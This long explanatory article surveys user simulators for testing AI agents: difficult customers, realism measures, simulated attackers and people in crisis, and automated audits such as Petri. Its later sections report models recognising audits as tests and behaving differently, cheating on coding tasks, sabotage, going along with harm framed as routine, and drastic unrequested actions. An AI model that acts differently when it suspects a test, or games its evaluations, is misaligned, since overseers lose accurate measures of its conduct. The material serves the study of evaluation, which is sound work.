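Adding an unavailable request can also change which outcome is right. One simulated traveller wants to make sure that a guesthouse accepts pets, which the agent can't check. The scoring rule still requires a booking, but a real traveller with a dog might not want the room without that assurance. The extra requests are optional under the simulator's instruction, but the agent doesn't know this and could fail for carefully holding off on the booking.

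### Whether a person would behave like this

To test realism, Shim and colleagues had nine people compare pairs of conversations, one from their simulator and one from the prompt-only version, and choose the more realistic difficult customer. Their simulator won about 70% of the comparisons overall. For single behaviours, its share ranged from two-thirds for digression to 100% for incomplete messages.

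This shows that the rewriting improves on a plain prompt, but not that the simulated customers resemble people, because the comparison included no real customers. The judges may also have favoured whichever customer displayed the behaviour more obviously. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of caricature in language-model simulations, defines a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates a subject's defining traits in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. A very recognisable impatient customer may therefore be a caricature.

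The evidence that real users behave in these ways is uneven. The examples of incomplete messages came from real chats, so people certainly write that way. The idea that customers get upset when someone ignores their small talk comes partly from call-centre advice on talkative callers. People may care much less whether a chatbot responds to their holiday plans, yet the assumption that they get upset triggers the complaints in the condition that reduces assistants' performance most.

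Another approach is to learn difficult behaviour from records of people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) introduces PPol (Persona Policies), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates instructions for the simulated customer. Each version is scored on how closely its customers match recorded human conversations on 19 features, such as message length and pushback, and on how well they cover the range of human behaviour. The task and its scoring rule stay the same. In a blind test on retail conversations, annotators judged PPol customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the ordinary simulator.

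Even when the search started from instructions to be polite, trusting and patient, it found simulated customers who matched people about as well. This suggests that the friction comes from the human data, not from the developers' idea of a difficult customer. But customers who sound human can give a less accurate success rate, as Kantharuban and Mueller found with PPol.

### Training on difficult customers

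Shim and colleagues also used their customers to train an agent. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3b, a small model, on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations. They trained one version only on conversations with cooperative customers, and another on a mix in which 40% of the conversations had cooperative customers and 15% had each of the four difficult kinds.

| Customer in the test | Trained on cooperative customers | Trained on the mixture |
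|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Unavailable requests | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digression | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

The mixture did not lower success with cooperative customers, and three-fifths of the gain came from unavailable requests. Doubling the share of incomplete messages raised success with the customers who sent them to 82.3% but left the average almost unchanged, at 86.6%. The main weakness is that the same simulator produced both the training conversations and the test, which can exaggerate the gain, as it did for Suh and colleagues.

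*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports a test in which 36 people held 239 chats with two agents, one trained on ordinary simulated conversations and the other on a mixture that included PPol customers. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of its chats and took unwanted actions in 10.2%, compared with 29.5% and 18.6% for the other agent. If the chats were split evenly, chance alone could easily produce the difference in success, but a comparison that allowed for differences between tasks put the odds of success about twice as high for the agent trained on the mixture. The participants also saw optional suggestions for how to behave, so they weren't entirely natural customers.

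### When a trait turns into a caricature

The easiest way to make a difficult customer is to write the difficulty into the prompt. The τ-bench instructions already include notes on character, such as that Mei Davis is sad and very brief. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) removed such notes from 164 tasks and compared how six models played the customer with and without them.

Models playing customers sometimes exaggerate their notes about the customer into behaviour that no real customer would show, which has been called "Directive Amplification". When the note described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote sobs and choked-back tears into its messages as stage directions. GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now."

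| Model playing the customer | Sign of exaggeration | With notes | Without notes | Agent's retail success with notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out gestures | 8.6% | 0.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out gestures | 19.4% | 10.9% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Words of frustration | 16.7% | 2.1% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | Words of frustration | 1.2% | 0.9% | 60.5% | 77.2% |

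GPT-5-mini's messages also grew from an average of 514 characters to 1,218. The same note therefore produces different customers with different models, so a shop that changes its simulator can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

Without the notes, the agent's average success rate across the six simulators rose from 61.4% to 68.4% on retail tasks and stayed about the same on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the notes add artificial difficulty. Exaggeration doesn't seem to be the main reason, though. The largest rise, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o, which hardly exaggerated, while the rise with GPT-5-mini was only 1.8 points. Some notes may describe legitimate obstacles, such as a customer who says little. The language model that separated the notes from the tasks may also have made the instructions clearer.

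To avoid caricature, Zhu and colleagues replaced the notes with profiles of real WildChat users. Each profile pairs instructions, such as using "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with quotations from the user's messages that show the simulator how strongly to follow them. In a separate test on WildChat conversations, a judge model rated the simulator as matching the original user's linguistic style 26.2% of the time with a profile and 6.2% without. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, simulated the users and judged the matches, so an independent judge might give different figures.

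On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the average success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, compared with customers who had neither notes nor profiles. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but their own examples show that some of the failures were the simulator's:

- An agreeable customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. It accepted a cancellation at the first offer. The simulator had abandoned its task, so the failure says nothing about the agent.
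- A terse customer told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" and left out the instruction not to change other passengers' bookings. The agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. A more careful agent might have asked, but the customer had withheld something essential.
- A customer who wanted compensation wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent cancelled the booking. This failure counts against the agent, which could have checked what the customer meant before doing something irreversible.

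Zhu and colleagues don't say how often each of these happened, so we can't tell how much of the drop of about three points came from the agent and how much from the simulator. Their prompt probably contributed to the problem, because it gave the customer's style the highest priority. It is safer to write the cooperative message first, then change its style and check that nothing is missing, as Shim and colleagues do for incomplete messages.

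Even when the model doesn't exaggerate a trait, the trait can change behavior it shouldn't affect. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), simulated users of recommendation systems have an "activity" trait that should determine only how long they keep browsing. Strengthening it also made them choose items further from their stated tastes. Similarly, a simulated customer told to be impatient might accept a worse refund.

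Changing one trait at a time makes such effects easier to notice. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer support agents for online shops, tried every combination of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. The agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient, clear customers. Anger alone lowered this to 55.0%, impatience alone to 48.1%, vagueness alone to 45.0%, and all three together to 40.0%. The researchers used only 20 tasks, which they picked because the customer's persona strongly affected them, so ordinary tasks would probably show smaller drops. A vague customer may also leave out something essential, and the success rate alone can't show whether that happened.

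### Simulators that lose the task as it grows

Difficult customers often have complicated problems, and the longer the instruction, the more details a simulator can leave out. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, using 2,000 tasks from WildChat with one to seven sub-goals each. A sub-goal is one piece of information or one requirement that the user should convey.

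They also trained a successor to UserLM-8b, called UserLM-2.0. They first fine-tuned a model on WildChat and then used reinforcement learning, with this reward for each simulated conversation:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instruction, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a classifier labels the conversation as real, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once the user has conveyed everything and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too early. The researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps, because the simulator learned to get past a fixed classifier by keeping to a narrow range of message and conversation lengths.

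A conversation counted as valid if it had a quality score of 1, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. These figures are averages, and the share of valid conversations falls steeply as tasks grow.

| User | Coverage, one sub-goal | Coverage, seven | Valid, one sub-goal | Valid, seven |
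|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 88% | 47% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 97% | 78% | 21% | 0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 99% | 79% | 91% | 13% |
| Real users | 100% | 99% | 88% | 82% |

When a task has seven sub-goals, UserLM-8b leaves out three to four on average, and UserLM-2.0 leaves out one or two. An assistant that has to meet all seven will then appear to fail because the simulator never told it some of the requirements. The comparison with real users is somewhat unfair to the simulators, because the researchers derived the sub-goals from the real users' conversations but gave the simulators a more abstract description, so the simulators may never have received some of the details they left out.

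The 80% threshold is also too low for a test like τ-bench, where one missing detail can make the correct outcome impossible. A conversation that conveys six of seven sub-goals counts as valid under this threshold but would fail the goal-alignment check of Shim and colleagues. UserLM-2.0 has been trained only for chats without tools, so a shop would have to add a tracker and test the combination on its own tasks.

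Repeating a run until it produces a valid conversation can also bias the result. The effect is small when 3% of runs fail, but at seven sub-goals UserLM-2.0 needs about eight attempts for each valid conversation. In some of the discarded conversations, the simulated user may have stopped early because the assistant answered poorly, and the test should count those as failures. A shop should keep the discarded runs, report their number and read a sample to find out whether the simulator or the assistant was responsible.

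## Testing with rare, vulnerable and hostile users

Any shop's records include customers who ramble or forget their order number, but they seldom include people in serious danger or people trying to make the assistant break its rules. Testing programs also produce text that no person would write. How realistic each of these inputs must be depends on who might send it.

### People in crisis, attackers and impossible users

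Emergencies are rare even in conversations with a mental-health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, studied the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly selected conversations and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six.

However many users in crisis a test simulates, they have to write as real ones do, because the assistant must recognise the danger from their words. Real users of the Ash app were often indirect. One had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and later messages that contained only the code did not trigger the app's safety classifier. Blunter messages make a test easier. On two of four published safety tests, Ash and six general-purpose models all scored close to 100%, so those tests can no longer show which is safer.

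A simulated attacker must have only the access a real one would have. Someone after a false refund can type messages and perhaps upload a photo, but can't rewrite the shop's instructions to its agent. If the simulated attacker can rewrite them, the test is about a break-in to the shop's systems rather than a dishonest customer. The attacker doesn't have to sound like a typical customer, since anyone can paste in a prompt from the internet, as hundreds of WildChat users did.

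One kind of text that no person would compose is a string of apparent gibberish that a search program has found to disrupt a model's behavior. A fraudster could copy such a string from a website, so it belongs in a test of fraud, but not in a test of how the assistant treats a frightened teenager.

Simulated users can also behave in impossible ways. In one conversation from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT with simulated delusional users, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently chatting throughout. ChatGPT responded positively, which the researchers reasonably treat as a sign that it lacked grounding in reality. But the episode is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats real patients.

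### Why past frequency is a poor guide to attackers

If a shop finds no case of some behaviour in 10,000 randomly selected conversations, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that next month's customers will behave like last month's. This is reasonable for spelling mistakes or family emergencies, which don't depend on how the shop's agent works.

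Attackers do what works. Nobody tries to trick an agent into issuing a refund before it can issue one, so the record contains no attempts and can't be used to predict how many there will be once the shop adds a refund tool. If the shop then trains the agent to resist false claims about missing parcels, the same people may switch to false claims about damaged goods, which were rare in last month's record.

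An attacker also loses very little when an attempt fails. Suppose each new wording has a probability p of tricking the agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n wordings succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, a test with ten wordings will almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of success. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked.

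### Why the search needs a limit

By this argument alone, a tester could fail every assistant. A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so almost any reply has some tiny chance of appearing, and a tester with unlimited attempts will eventually get a harmful one. Finding a failure therefore doesn't by itself distinguish a careless assistant from a careful one.

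Agents differ in how much effort it takes to trick them. Suppose one new wording in 20 tricks agent A, and one in 20,000 tricks agent B. At five minutes per attempt, an attacker needs an average of 100 minutes to trick A and almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to trick B. Nobody will spend that long on a small refund, but somebody might for a larger prize, and a program that writes the attempts greatly reduces the effort. Testers should decide how many attempts to allow based on what an attacker stands to gain and what tools are available, and report how many attempts each failure took.

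A test can also include too few requests to find rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe replies in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests.

A tester can freely vary the circumstances and wording of simulated users in crisis, as long as a real person in that situation might write the resulting messages. Limiting how much effort or money these users can spend is the wrong constraint, because people in crisis aren't searching for a weakness in the assistant.

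### Searching among natural-sounding prompts

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, limits its search to plausible prompts. Its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes how Transluce used reinforcement learning to train models to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in other models.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and rare behaviour provides hardly any. If a harmful reply appears once in a million attempts, thousands of trials will probably all score zero, so the scores don't distinguish a slightly better prompt from a worse one. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's chief scientist explains how to solve this by drawing replies from a second model, called the proposal model. The researchers can then calculate how likely the tested model was to give those replies, and so get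 a lower limit on how often the behaviour occurs. Transluce calls this limit the **propensity bound**.

In simplified form, a bound of this type is

ln P ≥ average of [ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

P is the probability that the tested model shows the behaviour after a given prompt, and y is a reply from the proposal model that shows the behaviour. The tested model writes exactly that reply with probability p(y), and the proposal model writes it with probability q(y).

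Suppose only three harmful replies are possible and the tested model gives each with a probability of one in a million, so P is three in a million. If the proposal model writes all three equally often, the bound is also three in a million. If it writes only one of them, the bound drops to one in a million, which underestimates P but is still a valid lower bound. The search can keep improving its prompts by raising the bound, long before a harmful reply appears in ordinary sampling.

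A natural-sounding prompt isn't necessarily one that people send, and the bound for one prompt doesn't show how often users will write similar prompts. The method is best at showing that ordinary language can trigger a failure. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) lists more than 1,300 behaviours that automated methods brought out in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The behaviours range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm.

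### Automated audits

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, simulates the user and the rest of the assistant's situation. A tester writes a short scenario, called a seed instruction. One language model, the auditor, then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. After many turns, another model judges the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. In a first trial, Petri found problems with all 14 leading models tested, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025).

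Because the auditor invents so much, the tested model can often work out that the situation isn't real. Following earlier work by other researchers, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates the clues by source. Some come from the task, which may require giving the model unusual authority or secret information. Removing these would defeat the purpose of the test. Others come from the environment, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results, and are generally avoidable. This distinction is close to the one between wanted and unwanted differences, though Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between the two sources isn't always clear.

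Version 2.0 added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite of any that seem implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, adding concrete names and background and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced how often the tested model voiced awareness of a test by a median of 37.2%. The revised scenarios alone reduced it by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

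After the revisions, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some of them had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. A lower score can therefore mean that the test didn't present the temptation clearly enough.

Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs the tested model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

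### When the model recognises the test

An implausible simulated attacker can spoil a test even if real attackers would use the same attack. For example, a shop might test its agent with a simulated fraudster who writes flawless paragraphs and makes each threat slightly worse than the last. If the agent concludes that this is a test, it may refuse a refund that it would have paid to a real fraudster. The shop would then overestimate how well the agent resists fraud.

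*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which some models said in 17–21% of cases that they suspected a test. Models can also have suspicions that they don't write down, so researchers measure whether a model can tell a test from real use.

The **realism win rate** is the share of pairs in which a judge model, given one audit transcript and one real transcript, picks the audit as the more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in coding scenarios by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

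Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's actions before it was sent. The auditor rewrote the action, and the copy chose whichever version looked more like real use. At each turn, they ran four such chains of two revisions each and kept the best result.

| Tested model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, with revisions | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
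| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

These models still recognise the improved audits easily, partly for reasons unrelated to hostile users. Even when the researchers started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, no single method brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

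### What greater realism does to the failures

The revisions also changed what happened in the audits, which became longer, more gradual and less blatant, so the last column of the table does not prove that three of the models had behaved better in the original audits because they recognised them as tests. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the harm was stated openly in the original audits, but it was more likely to go along when a plausible person made the harm part of routine work. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come largely from drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the realistic audits never created the situation that triggered those steps.

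The results therefore can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of facing a different test. Other evidence is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks when the audits became more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite an audit of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave together cut measured sabotage to almost zero, which suggests that an artificial test can overstate danger as well as understate it.

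Searching for failures and improving realism also both take computing power, so doing more of one leaves less for the other. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried skipping the revision of each message and letting the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30, with several lines of attack. The worst line in each audit produced more concerning behaviour than the revised audits did, but was much less realistic. They recommend the longer search to find as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, and the realistic audits when a model might be gaming the test.

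Pushing for realism can even defeat the test's purpose. With GPT-5.5 as the critic, a score for how well the audit followed its scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's comments usually pushed towards ordinary conversation, and only about 9% of them mentioned the audit's goal, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

### Why real crises can look like tests

A simulated user can be well made and still have a low realism win rate. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. It also judged conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations to be less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. If a team made its simulated users more ordinary until such a judge found them realistic, it would no longer be testing with the kinds of users it wanted.

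Comparing audits with real conversations from similar situations reduces this problem. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* compares audits with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation. When the auditor could call a language model that had seen many real prompts and imitated them, the audits' win rate on first messages rose from 23% to 47%, so they did almost as well as real messages. The win rate on whole conversations didn't improve.

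The judge's reasoning suggests why. Complaints about unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7% of transcripts, but the judge still cited harmful subject matter and stories that developed too neatly. In one case it wrote that people in real mental-health crises "rarely follow such a neat narrative arc". When the judge misclassified real conversations as tests, it also cited harmful subject matter, but rarely the way the story developed. Testers should therefore keep the subject matter and make the story less neat, for instance by letting the simulated user change topic, leave a question unanswered or come back later about something trivial.

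### A simulator trained to pass for a real user

*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) bears on whether realism makes it harder to find failures. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes the mental-health assistant Ash, built simulated users of it. "Adversarial" refers to a contest between two models during training, not to hostile users.

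The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 real sessions, with the consent of the users. For each message, the simulator received a profile of the user, summaries of earlier sessions, recent messages and a summary of the session it was to re-create. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to estimate after each user message the probability p that the session was real. The score for message t was

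rₜ = ln[pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] − ln[pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁)]

A message scores about +1.4 if it moves the discriminator's estimate from 50% to 80%, and about −1.4 if it moves the estimate from 50% to 20%. At the points with the highest and lowest scores, the simulator wrote eight alternative messages. The researchers paired good alternatives with bad ones and trained the simulator to prefer the good ones. They did this three times, with a new discriminator each time.

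To test the simulators, the researchers ran conversations with 14 versions of the chatbot and had GPT-5 look for more than 35 kinds of problem, such as dismissive replies, repeated questions and failure to follow the crisis protocol. Problems appeared in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages to real users, 0.98% to 2.54% of its messages to prompted models playing users, and 3.07% to 3.31% of its messages to the fine-tuned simulators.

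The increase came from ordinary fine-tuning, before the contest began. The contest improved the match with real users on two other measures: the correlation between chatbots' problem rates with simulated users and with real users, and the KL divergence between the kinds of problem found, where lower is better.

| Simulator | Correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.484 | 1.566 |
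| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.528 | 0.671 |
| After round 1 | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| After round 2 | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| After round 3 | 0.781 | 0.148 |

Fine-tuning alone gave nearly the right number of problems but did slightly worse than the prompted version of the same model on both measures in the table. With only 14 chatbots, a measured correlation of 0.818 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. Each simulator also comes from a single training run. The drop in divergence is more convincing than the correlations because it is large.

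The simulators still didn't pass for real users in long conversations. The discriminator's accuracy was close to 50% after the first message, but the researchers' figures for the 25th turn are 87% and 90%, even though they describe its accuracy as falling almost to chance.

Their other check on the simulator is weaker than they suggest. They trained three chatbots on simulated conversations to reduce problems, but this failed. The simulator predicted that problems would increase in all three.

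| Chatbot | Simulated users, before and after | Real users, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The researchers report that all three moved in the same direction with simulated users as with real ones, but C didn't. With real users, only A's change was statistically significant. They ran this check with the simulator that had only been fine-tuned, so the check provides no evidence about the contest.

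### Whether realism and failure-finding conflict

In tests of the chatbot Ash on everyday problems, making simulated users more like real ones exposed more faults, because real users resist more. The prompted simulators were too agreeable. They committed to some healthy change in about 40% of messages, compared with about 15% for real users, and they seldom disagreed or asked what the chatbot meant.

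Some of this follows from what the researchers counted as a problem. An invented fact about the user counts as a hallucination only if the user objects, and a circular conversation counts only if the user shows frustration. A compliant simulated user therefore lowers the count of problems even when the chatbot makes the same mistakes. The measure is suitable for predicting what real users will complain about, but less so for finding every mistake, especially with vulnerable people who may believe what the chatbot invents.

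A test that matches the real mix of users can include too few rare cases to reveal a failure. If 1% of sessions involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, as in the sample by Stamatis and colleagues, 2,000 realistic sessions will include about 20. A chatbot that mishandles one in 50 such sessions has only about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once during the test.

Fine-tuning may also make rare users harder to simulate. The simulator's vocabulary became less varied as the training data grew from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions. The researchers attribute this to the simulator learning common patterns at the expense of rare ones. The contest restored much of the variety, but they didn't report whether it also restored unusual behaviour in a crisis.

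Each simulated session starts from the summary of a real one, so a tester could select only summaries of sessions that involved a crisis. The simulated users would then probably write much as real people in crisis do, but appear, say, a hundred times as often as in real use. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues didn't try this, and the training data would need to include enough real crises for the simulator to learn from.

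### Simulated delusions and real chat logs

Delusions offer the best opportunity to compare simulated users with real conversations. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 personas based on 40 case reports, and simulated each persona's growing distress with and without a delusion. Across 4,200 conversations, six models were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when the distress was part of a delusion.

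The paired design makes this result less dependent on perfect realism. If the simulated users describe their distress too clearly, they do so in both versions, so much of the effect cancels out, but the effect of an exaggerated delusion would not. Two raters with clinical training confirmed that the messages mostly showed the intended level of distress, with weaker agreement on whether they contained a delusion (0.81 and 0.57 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement). The raters were checking whether the simulator followed its instructions, so their ratings don't establish that real people write that way.

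In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used real conversations, taking 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had suffered psychological harm, mostly after long exchanges with GPT-4o. At each of the user's messages, they gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point and judged its reply. The next message came from the log again, so the user's words were authentic but weren't a response to what the newer model had written. A simulated user can respond to the newer model, but its words aren't those of a real user.

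Conversation length made a large difference. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and this rose to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Simulated conversations are usually much shorter, with 16 turns in *Lost in Delusion* and 20 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes the collection behind the excerpts. Half of its 4,761 conversations had about 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must contain many of the messages.

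Short simulations may therefore be too easy a test for the assistant. Aquilina and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 endorsed the user's delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies and described the model as essentially immune. With real excerpts, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of replies. The two figures come from different models and scoring rules, and Moore and colleagues had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error. Moore and colleagues considered comparing real and simulated users directly but found the experiment too difficult to design. Such an experiment would also face an ethical obstacle, because it would expose people in crisis to assistants that might harm them.

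*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a longer simulation, with 60 sessions for each simulated user. A scripted crisis after the 30th session tests how the assistant behaves when the user later insists that everything is fine.

Such subtlety matters more with newer models. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal crisis, psychosis or mania, according to Axios's *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most would still help with a task such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test in which the simulated user announces the crisis in the first message would miss that failure.

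## Why a divergence score cannot say which differences are wanted

A divergence score gets worse both when a shop adds fraudsters to its simulated users and when they thank the agent too often. A larger record of real conversations would solve some of the problems with telling these cases apart, but not the most basic one.

### The score does not depend on what the behaviour is

Suppose a shop sorts customers' behaviour into four clusters and compares two simulators with its real customers.

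| Behaviour | Real customers | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Full requests | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Effusive thanks | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Threats | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Both simulators score about 0.30 on forward KL, which measures missed behaviour, and about 0.74 on backward KL, which measures invented behaviour. But only B could help the shop find out whether its agent gives in to threats.

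The formulas add up one term per cluster, and each term contains only the real and simulated shares, so swapping the labels "effusive thanks" and "threats" never changes the score. The same is true of any measure calculated from the shares alone, and more data would only make the estimates of the shares more precise.

The shop could leave threats out of the comparison and rescale the other shares. B's forward KL would then fall to 0.003, while A's would stay at 0.30. But the shop can't tell from the shares which cluster to leave out. Another shop might leave out thanks instead, because it wants to know whether its agent gets careless with customers who praise everything.

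A fault can even improve a score. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted faults in their simulator, which replayed real work sessions. One fault made it stop too early. The intact simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so stopping early brought the length and mix of actions in its conversations closer to the real ones, and the similarity scores for those features rose.

The researchers also replaced some of the simulated users with ones who approved broken work. When they replaced between a tenth and half of the users, none of their four measures of population similarity picked out the altered groups better than chance. One measure did so perfectly, but only when they replaced every user.

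### Too few conversations to tell rare from never

If 5,000 recorded conversations contain no threats, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 600 per million, at 95% confidence. At 600 per million, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.0006)^5,000, or about 5%. A shop that handles a million conversations a year might therefore get anywhere from no threats to about 600.

Finding one threat narrows the range very little, to between about 5 and 1,100 per million. To show that the rate is below one per million, the shop would need about three million conversations without a threat, roughly three times the size of the original WildChat collection.

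A stress test may include a threat that only one customer in 10,000 makes, but it should not include behaviour that no real customer could show. A record of 5,000 real conversations will probably contain neither.

Clustering makes rare behaviour even harder to see. With the 500 clusters that Mehri and colleagues used, the average cluster contains ten real and ten simulated conversations. Two or three real customers who make threats would probably end up in a larger cluster of annoyed customers. If a stress test adds enough threats to form their own cluster, that cluster may contain no real customers. The backward KL penalty then depends on what share of real customers the researchers assign to that cluster in place of zero.

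Suppose 5% of simulated customers make threats and none of the 5,000 real ones do:

| Assumed real share of the threat cluster | Where the figure comes from | Amount added to the backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per million | Smoothing that adds 1/500 to every share and rescales | 0.08 |
| 600 per million | The highest rate compatible with the record | 0.22 |
| 1 per million | A guess that threats are extremely rare | 0.54 |
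| 0.4 per million | Smoothing that adds 1/500 of a conversation to every cluster | 0.59 |

The two smoothing methods give penalties that differ by a factor of seven for the same conversations. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem but barely distinguishes rare behavior from behavior that never occurs. The threats add 0.017 to the divergence if real customers never make them, and 0.016 if they make them 600 times per million.

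### How users behave depends on the assistant

Even a very large record shows only how certain people treated a certain assistant, which for WildChat means GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured how much users' pushback depends on the assistant's reply. Huang searched WildChat for replies that clearly challenged or clearly endorsed a position the user had stated, then used a language model to classify whether the user's next message pushed back, for example by disputing the reply. Among users who answered, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement.

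By these figures, users would push back about 9% of the time against an assistant that challenges them in a tenth of such replies and endorses their position in the rest. The same users would push back about 14% of the time against a blunter assistant that challenges them in half of its replies. A simulator that correctly reproduced the 14% rate would seem to push back too much if the shop compared it with conversations with the first assistant. The shift may be smaller in practice, because Huang selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50, only 8–10% of users pushed back.

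A simulator can also match how often people push back without matching when they do it. GPT-6 Luna, continuing the same conversations, pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements, 27.1% of the time. When Huang showed it examples of real replies, the rate fell to about 24%, closer to the human rate, but still didn't differ between the two situations. A measure based on overall frequencies would show this as an improvement.

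Part of the problem is how to define pushback. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the assistant had misread its request. If all such replies count as pushback, Luna reacts to challenges about as strongly as real users do.

A clearer difference is that Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model. The table shows how often users pushed back:

| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
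|---|---|---|
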